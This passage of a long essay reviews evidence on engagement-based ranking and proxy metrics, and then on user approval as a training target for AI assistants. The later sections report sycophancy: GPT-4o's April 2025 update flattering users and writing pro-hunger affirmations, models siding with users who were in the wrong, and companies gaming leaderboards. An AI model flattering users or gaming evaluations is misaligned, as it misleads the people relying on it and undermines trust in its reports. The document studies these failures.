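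This last analysis was exploratory and drew on a pool of only twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People may welcome polite tweets from the other side if the software can find them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side.

The audit has other weaknesses. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. People who enjoy arguments may also not admit it in a survey. Milli and colleagues checked the participants' descriptions of the tweets by putting the same questions to GPT-4, a language model, and got broadly similar results, but this check can't show whether people told the truth about what they wanted.

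### Borderline posts and "meaningful social interactions"

In a 2018 note on how Facebook governed content, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's own data showed posts get more engagement on average the closer they come to breaking its rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. This seemed to happen however strict the rules were. If so, stricter rules would only change which posts got the most engagement, so he proposed showing posts to fewer people the closer they came to breaking the rules.

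*The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. When a team trained software to demote such posts, people opened Facebook less often, and the company settled for a weaker version. This is stronger evidence against engagement as a measure of what users want than long sessions would be, because a change that was an improvement by users' own account reduced visits. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, however, watch time recovered within three months, so a company can't assume either outcome when it improves quality.

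Facebook made the best-known attempt to choose a better kind of engagement in January 2018. It announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking, which it called "meaningful social interactions", over videos and news that people watched passively. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The change appeared to be a sincere effort to count something closer to what users valued.

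In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described internal documents about the change. In an early version of the formula, a like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30. For the two posts in the earlier example, a weight of 30 on comments gives A a score of 0.40 and B 0.94, so B, which starts more conversation, ranks well above A even if the commenters are arguing. According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new formula. Facebook answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

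That answer is partly fair, because the documents showed what staff believed and what some parties had told them, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test. But the episode does show how a formula can change the supply of posts, an effect that the chronological-feed experiments were too small to detect. The 2018 formula no longer applies, at least to political posts, since Facebook removed their weights for comments and shares in 2021.

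### Switching the algorithm on

More recent experiments have not needed a platform's cooperation. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues relied on X letting people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could test what happens when people start using an algorithm, whereas the 2020 experiments could test only what happens when they stop.

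Ranking made people use X more. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 82% of the people who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The share of posts from news organisations was 27% in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. Switching had no significant effect on how satisfied people were with their lives.

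The ranked feed also made some political opinions more conservative, by about 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index, but did not change affective polarization. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who saw the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. But the study could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed simply react differently.

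If the first explanation is right, revealed preference is a less reliable guide to what users want. A company normally treats the accounts someone follows as good evidence of what they want, but some of those choices result from what the algorithm showed them earlier, so the company is partly measuring its own influence. The explanation would also help explain why the 2020 experiments found so little, since participants had built their networks under the algorithm and kept them in the chronological feed.

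None of this shows that ranking by engagement favours conservatives. X may have designed its algorithm with aims besides engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on who owns the platform.

### Re-ranking the feed from outside

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, in which the researchers used a browser extension to reorder feeds themselves. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of contempt for opponents or for democratic rules. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. For the last seven days, the extension moved them far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

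People who saw fewer of them felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about 5 points less anger and the second about 5 points more, also out of 100. Anger over the whole week did not differ significantly, so that effect was probably brief.

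Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, and they suggest that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. The evidence for this is thin because the study was too small to distinguish even a doubling from chance. When the extension added hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The study also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones, which counts against the simple view that outrage drives engagement.

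The experiment by Stray and colleagues was larger and longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, using one of five methods. Two methods moved posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher in the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

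| Outcome, averaged over the five methods | Change compared with the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between own and other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.04 standard deviations |

If each platform had already found the ranking that keeps people longest, any change outsiders made to it should have reduced the time people spent. This happened on Facebook but not on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may still be able to make changes that benefit society without hurting their business. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers and started from posts that each platform had already selected, so the result doesn't show that a company could ignore engagement altogether.

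The fall in polarization is small, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so chance is a more serious possibility than the usual 5% threshold suggests. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. People's experience got slightly worse, mostly because of two methods, adding news and adding posts that defied stereotypes. Perhaps these additions pushed out posts that people valued, or perhaps bad news is unpleasant. There was no effect on wellbeing.

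These field experiments changed feeds for limited groups. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) instead studies the feedback loop in which people's clicks change the ranking and the ranking changes what others click on. In its controlled experiment, personalized rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. A controlled setting can isolate this loop, but it leaves out the friends, habits and other news sources that also influence real users.

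### For which posts and which people

On this evidence, engagement is a reasonable guide to what people want from entertainment, hobbies and news from friends, where they seldom regret what held their attention. It is probably more reliable for comparing items on the same subject than items on different subjects. If more people finish one bread recipe than another, the first is probably better, but more people may linger over a political quarrel than over either recipe just because they find it harder to look away.

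Engagement is a poor guide to which political posts users want, since Twitter users wanted the political posts that engagement-based ranking selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. Engagement is an even worse guide for posts that come close to breaking a platform's rules, if Zuckerberg's description was accurate. A team could give predicted engagement less weight for both kinds of post and keep using it as before for other subjects.

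People also differ in self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some guests can't stop eating nuts and others have no trouble stopping. Engagement misleads most about people who are trying to cut down, because every lapse looks like enthusiasm. It can also mislead about committed users. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people who had opted out of the ranked feed used X slightly more often than those who had left it on. A company that looked only at their activity could not tell that they had turned down its main product.

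Even a perfect record of what each user wants would leave out the interests of other people. The Twitter users who chose their own tweets kept the ones attacking their opponents. When Stray and colleagues showed people more news, they disliked the other party a little less but also enjoyed social media a little less. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much weight to give users' enjoyment against the interests of the people they live among.

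## Whether a better metric solves the problem

A team that finds engagement misleading will usually look for a number closer to what it cares about. Advocates of more and better measurement recommend this, and it sometimes works. One of the clearest successes comes from American health care.

### A health algorithm with the wrong label

Many American health systems offer extra nurses and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. This extra care is expensive, so software scores patients to find those with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used scoring system at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

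The software's makers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, and they treated high costs as a sign of great need. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in dealings with doctors. Even a perfect forecast of costs would therefore have understated how ill Black patients were.

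A simulation estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models on the hospital's own records and changed only the label, the quantity the model learns to predict.

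| What the model predicted | Share of all costs due to the top 3% | Share of the top 3% who were Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, though the model became somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. That share is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year concerned, which isn't available when a forecast is made.

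The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in the records of more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Doctors' judgement had reduced the bias much less, since the patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

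The hospital had several advantages that a feed team lacks. Its records already contained a better measure than cost, and almost everyone agreed that the programme was for sick people. Patients also had little reason or opportunity to change their number of chronic conditions to influence the software's results.

### Watch time and surveys

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. People click before they have seen a video, so clicks reward an enticing title. Someone who watches for ten minutes has also seen whether the video delivers what the title promised. Staff from other platforms had similarly noticed that actions requiring time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than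 quick ones.

Watch time still doesn't show whether a viewer is absorbed or wishes they could stop. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used surveys about individual items in this way. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

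Such a weak prediction can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, then on average:

expected answer = 0.2 × predicted score

Predicted scores and user ratings are both measured in standard deviations from the average post. The highest predicted score among 100 posts is about 2.5, and the formula implies that users would rate that post about 0.5 above average. With perfect predictions, users would rate the top post about 2.5 above average, so the team gets a fifth of the possible improvement. This assumes the formula holds for extreme scores as well as ordinary ones, which the results on heavy-tailed errors give reason to doubt.

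Survey answers also depend on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that platform staff often got different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger others. Many users give almost everything four or five out of five, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it distinguishes poorly between good and excellent posts. YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three other positive ratings in between.

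Surveys have one clear advantage over clicks and likes, because a platform can send a survey to a random sample of users, while a small group of very active users produces most of the engagement. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Some researchers want users' survey answers to affect rankings more directly. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes an experiment with Meta employees in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. But a platform can say that it uses surveys without disclosing how much weight they carry. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing, despite its talk of satisfaction.

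### Quality scores and Facebook's long holdout

A quality score describes an item and doesn't depend on who is viewing it. It might reflect how informative an article is, how insulting a comment is, or how likely a link is to lead to spam. Some platforms pay people to assign the scores, and others train software to imitate human raters.

YouTube uses outside evaluators' judgements to train models that find "borderline" videos, which it recommends less. The company says that in 2019 this reduced American viewers' watch time on such videos by 70%, counting only viewing that came from recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to. That is a large change in what people saw, but YouTube both decided what counted as borderline and measured the result.

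Quality scores often conflict with predicted engagement, especially for posts about politics and health. Most platforms still give these scores substantial weight in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues found that the staff at their workshop generally believed many quality scores increase retention in the long run, even when they reduce engagement at first.

The best evidence for this is a holdout experiment at Facebook, in which the company removed several quality terms from the feed-ranking formula for randomly chosen users. The terms that made the most difference had demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After one month, these users were more active than other users on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

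A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity on Facebook. The experiment doesn't show why the effect reversed. Perhaps people slowly learned that their feed was full of junk and used Facebook less. Facebook also kept changing its product over those two years, so it is hard to say exactly which differences the final comparison captured. And because the outcome was activity, the result doesn't show whether the people who used Facebook less were better off.

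### Bridging

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of left-leaning readers and 10% of right-leaning readers like post C, while 30% of each group like post D. If the groups are the same size, C has the higher average approval, 35% against 30%. A simple bridging score might instead use the lower of each post's two figures, which would rank D first, with 30% against 10%.

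An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience were usually of much higher quality than comments popular with only one side. Twitter used the same idea to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading tweets. Its researchers found that notes with diverse support were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

Bridging may rank a true statement that embarrasses one side below a pleasant remark about dogs, because the embarrassed side will support it less. Designers also have to decide which division to bridge. A post could win support from both Republicans and Democrats while insulting a minority with few members in either party.

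The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested this and other alternatives in ordinary use. In their call for entries, Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking methods and estimated that each test would cost about $50,000. Judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries. Three of the entries went into the experiment, along with two methods that the organisers chose.

In the combined results, these five methods reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 points and made people's experience of social media slightly worse. Stray and colleagues also found a fall of 0.027 standard deviations on a broader index of polarization. If the index followed a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random person with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time.

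Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations. Promoting posts with qualities such as compassion while demoting insults and outrage reduced it by 0.042. Promoting those qualities without demoting insults and outrage had no significant effect, but the experiment was too small to show that any method was better than another.

The method closest to bridging replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. It had no significant effect on polarization, and people spent less time on X. Because the method relied on predicted approval, its result is weak evidence about systems that use real votes.

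*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that a platform that adopted such methods would see larger effects. The challenge's browser extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Polarization in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so even a 1.5-point reduction would undo two and a half years of the increase. These arguments are reasonable, but writers might also learn to imitate compassion if it raised their ranking, and an extension that few people install can't test for that either.

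### Predicting the long run from the first two weeks

All these repairs raise a practical problem, because a company wants to know what a change will do over months or years but usually tests it for days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what the industry has learned about this, based on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The typical task it considers is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of people active each day six months later. The paper notes that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model.

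Participants generally agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make more interesting stories. In a study of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Researchers at Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

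The Netflix result is encouraging, but the 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes passed the test. If one change in ten passed, two unrelated verdicts would still agree 82% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same changes. Some agreement is also automatic, because a two-month average includes the first two weeks. And a two-month comparison might have missed the reversal in Facebook's holdout, which the company reported after two years.

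Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more likely. The first is pricing experiments, where customers may book at different times before a trip. The second is games that squeeze so much money out of players that the players leave. The third is changes to the quality or relevance of content, which account for several of the public examples.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
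|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

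In every case, lower quality produced more activity at first and less later. Short tests therefore seem least reliable for the feed changes that critics of engagement most often recommend.

Companies try to get around the problem with a surrogate, a short-run measure that predicts the long-run one. The best available surrogate is often the early value of the same measure, such as daily visits in the first week to predict daily visits in the sixth month. More complex formulas seldom predict much better, and managers distrust them when nobody can explain why the number changed.

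Analysts can also easily overestimate how well a surrogate predicts the long-term outcome. Suppose a change has no effect, but by chance the group that receives it has more keen users. That group will click more in the first week and visit more in the sixth month, so the change will seem to have raised both. Over many experiments, these chance differences will make the surrogate appear to predict the outcome even if no change had any effect. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into halves, then comparing the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other.

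A surrogate can also fail once a team pursues it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well, because the notifications caused the increase.

Participants therefore agreed that a company needs at least some long experiments to check its surrogates. Few companies have many such experiments, and teams usually stop a test early when its results are very bad, so there is less evidence about how harmful changes develop. The belief that reversals are rare rests mainly on the experience of people in the industry, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

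Even a perfect surrogate metric would predict only the company's long-term goal, usually retention or revenue. The participants all agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. A user who has tried three times to quit an app and still opens it every day counts as a success when the goal is retention. A company can therefore improve its retention forecasts for years without learning how much good its service does.

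### Checking the new metric

A company can check a retention forecast by waiting six months and counting who is still there, but it can't count welfare this way. To show that a new metric is closer to welfare than the old one, it needs another way to find out how well people are doing, such as a survey. This leads to the regress problem, because someone can ask how the company knows the survey is accurate, and then ask the same about whatever it checks the survey against.

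*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that the problem affects every stage of building an AI system. The goal software optimises is a proxy, and so are the data developers use to test it. Its example is software that predicts crime from records of past arrests, which reflect where police have been as well as where crimes happen. If police patrol the areas the software picks, they will make more arrests there, which will seem to confirm the software's predictions.

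Several platforms have tried different wordings for surveys about posts until they found a question whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If a company then cited such a survey as proof that its scores were right, the argument would be circular, because it chose the question for matching those scores.

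The health algorithm has this problem too. Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness largely by counting diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If Black patients got less care, their records probably missed some of their illnesses, and the new label would still understate their needs. Obermeyer and Mullainathan had found the same problem in their earlier study of strokes, where the records mostly reflected who used health care.

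### When a rough check is enough

The best reply to the regress is that a check doesn't have to be perfect. The first people to make thermometers had no thermometer to test them with, but they could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice, so they could reject any instrument that showed the opposite. They could do this even though touch couldn't tell them whether a bath was at 40 or 41 degrees.

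Blood tests and blood pressure readings provided an independent check on the health algorithm. Black patients had higher blood pressure than White patients with the same risk score, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements can miss people who never visit a clinic, but their results don't depend on how much the hospital has billed. The diagnoses and the measurements could both be wrong, but they would support the same false conclusion only if they erred in the same direction for different reasons.

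This kind of independence matters more than the number of checks. Suppose a team has no idea whether a new metric is better than the old one, and each check has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. If three independent checks all favour the new metric, the chance that it is better rises to about 93%, but it is only 70% if the checks share a flaw that makes them always right or wrong together.

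A rough check also works only when the difference between the metrics is large enough to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually move wellbeing, polarization and similar attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a holdout group.

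Narrower questions are often more useful. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unpleasant comparisons with other people by 2%, although it had no effect on general wellbeing. A team that only asked people how satisfied they were with their lives would probably have missed this small improvement in something people plausibly care about.

The measure used to check a ranking formula also has to stay out of that formula. Once software selects posts for their predicted star ratings, high ratings become weaker evidence that the posts are good. A team can reserve some survey questions for testing. In 2022, Facebook built a model that predicted when people would dismiss a post by clicking the X in its corner. Using it in ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and reduced the spread of inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%. The model had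 learned to predict dismissals, not survey answers, so the improvement in the survey is more convincing than a fall in dismissals would have been.

A better metric doesn't help much when people disagree about what it should represent. LaCroix argues that a system can only be aligned "enough" for particular people and with particular trade-offs. The old health software worked quite well for an insurer that wanted to forecast spending, but it failed Black patients who needed care. That dispute was easy to settle because the hospital's programme was supposed to help the sick. But more accurate surveys would not settle whether a feed is better if it reduces polarization but is less pleasant to use.

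## User approval as a training target for AI assistants

Many critics of engagement metrics want platforms to ask people what they value instead of tracking what they click. Companies that make AI assistants already do something similar when they train their models on people's preferences between answers. An opinion about an answer is closer to a considered judgement than a click is, but people can still prefer answers that aren't good for the user. The best-documented failure is sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with people or flatters them when a correction would be more useful.

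### From a vote to an objective

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that score well on a weighted mix of signals.

Companies often get such scores from a reward model like those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which predicts people's preferences. A common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, write for two options with scores a and b as:

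chance that people prefer A to B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores mean people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A leads by 1, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2.2, about 90%. Software looks for the scores that best fit the choices people made.

These scores reflect how often people prefer an answer, not how much is at stake for them. Suppose nine people in ten would slightly rather hear that their business plan is excellent, and the tenth would rather hear the truth because she is about to invest her savings. The flattering answer scores 2.2 higher than the candid one. Even the tenth person might choose the flattering answer if she doesn't yet know that the plan is bad.

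There is some evidence that people's choices reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models trained on their choices sometimes favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. An earlier study found it in models that had not yet been trained on people's preferences, though a later test did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models.

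### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update included fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score is given a weight of 0.5 and added to the primary score, the candid answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 0.95. At a weight of 2, the flattering answer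 leads by 2.3 to 2.0, although the primary scores have not changed.

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, were less comfortable. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it among its launch checks.

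OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

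By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two explanations, published within days of each other, had different emphases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. In the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI described the testers' doubts and committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before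 release.

OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence of a company using numbers to overrule people's judgement, because the company itself describes the decision that way. But it is also an early assessment by an interested party, and it gives no figures. In hindsight, the testers look wiser than they may have seemed at the time. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease in April was a weak warning.

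### What flattering answers do to people

The experiments suggest that many people do not notice flattery. Measuring long-term satisfaction is therefore probably not a good remedy, because people will not complain about flattery they do not notice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had agreed that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

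They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, they chatted with an AI model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people who received sycophantic answers with those who received critical ones.

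| Conflict | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined, with the answer credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warm tone did not significantly affect how people judged the conflict, so a company could not fix the problem just by making its assistant sound less friendly.

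The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no assistant, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with an assistant that was sycophantic, challenging or neutral. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking sides. Those with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the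 neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

That is a small difference on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. They found no significant effect on how much time participants spent with other people, how well they felt those people understood them, or how humble they were about their own opinions. The study's evidence about ratings is stronger. If a company had compared the two assistants by how helpful people found each conversation, the sycophantic one would have scored higher throughout the three weeks, and the ratings would have shown no downside.

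In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI planned to do, would therefore leave many users with the sycophantic one.

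These results also weaken the case for retention as a check. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, the reflective self knows how much good a visit does, but flattery can mislead that self too. Someone who wrongly believes that they won an argument on the merits has no reason to press thumbs-down that evening or six months later. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who had received sycophantic answers said they were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions.

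### How much approval flattery buys

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The default version had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 55% on neutral general-knowledge questions, but their scores diverged when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

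In one study, 200 people talked with one of the versions about policy questions, such as a four-day working week, then rated it on five-point scales. In the other, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
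|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but they liked the strongly sycophantic version no better than the default. If this holds more generally, a company that follows ratings has little to gain from extreme flattery, but it also has no reason to move from the default towards the accuracy-first version, since that would lower its ratings. The quality of the finished emails, which another AI model graded, did not differ significantly between versions.

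Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so small differences would have been hard to detect. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked the manner. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody rated an answer that had become wrong under pressure.

### Leaderboards as targets

Public votes also influence which models investors and customers consider the best. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot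 Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and argued that large companies had an unfair advantage because they could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest of 27 scores will tend to be too high, like the top score in a pool of posts.

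To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for the same release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Both gaps are small, since a 17-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 52% of contests, and a 38-point lead about 55%.

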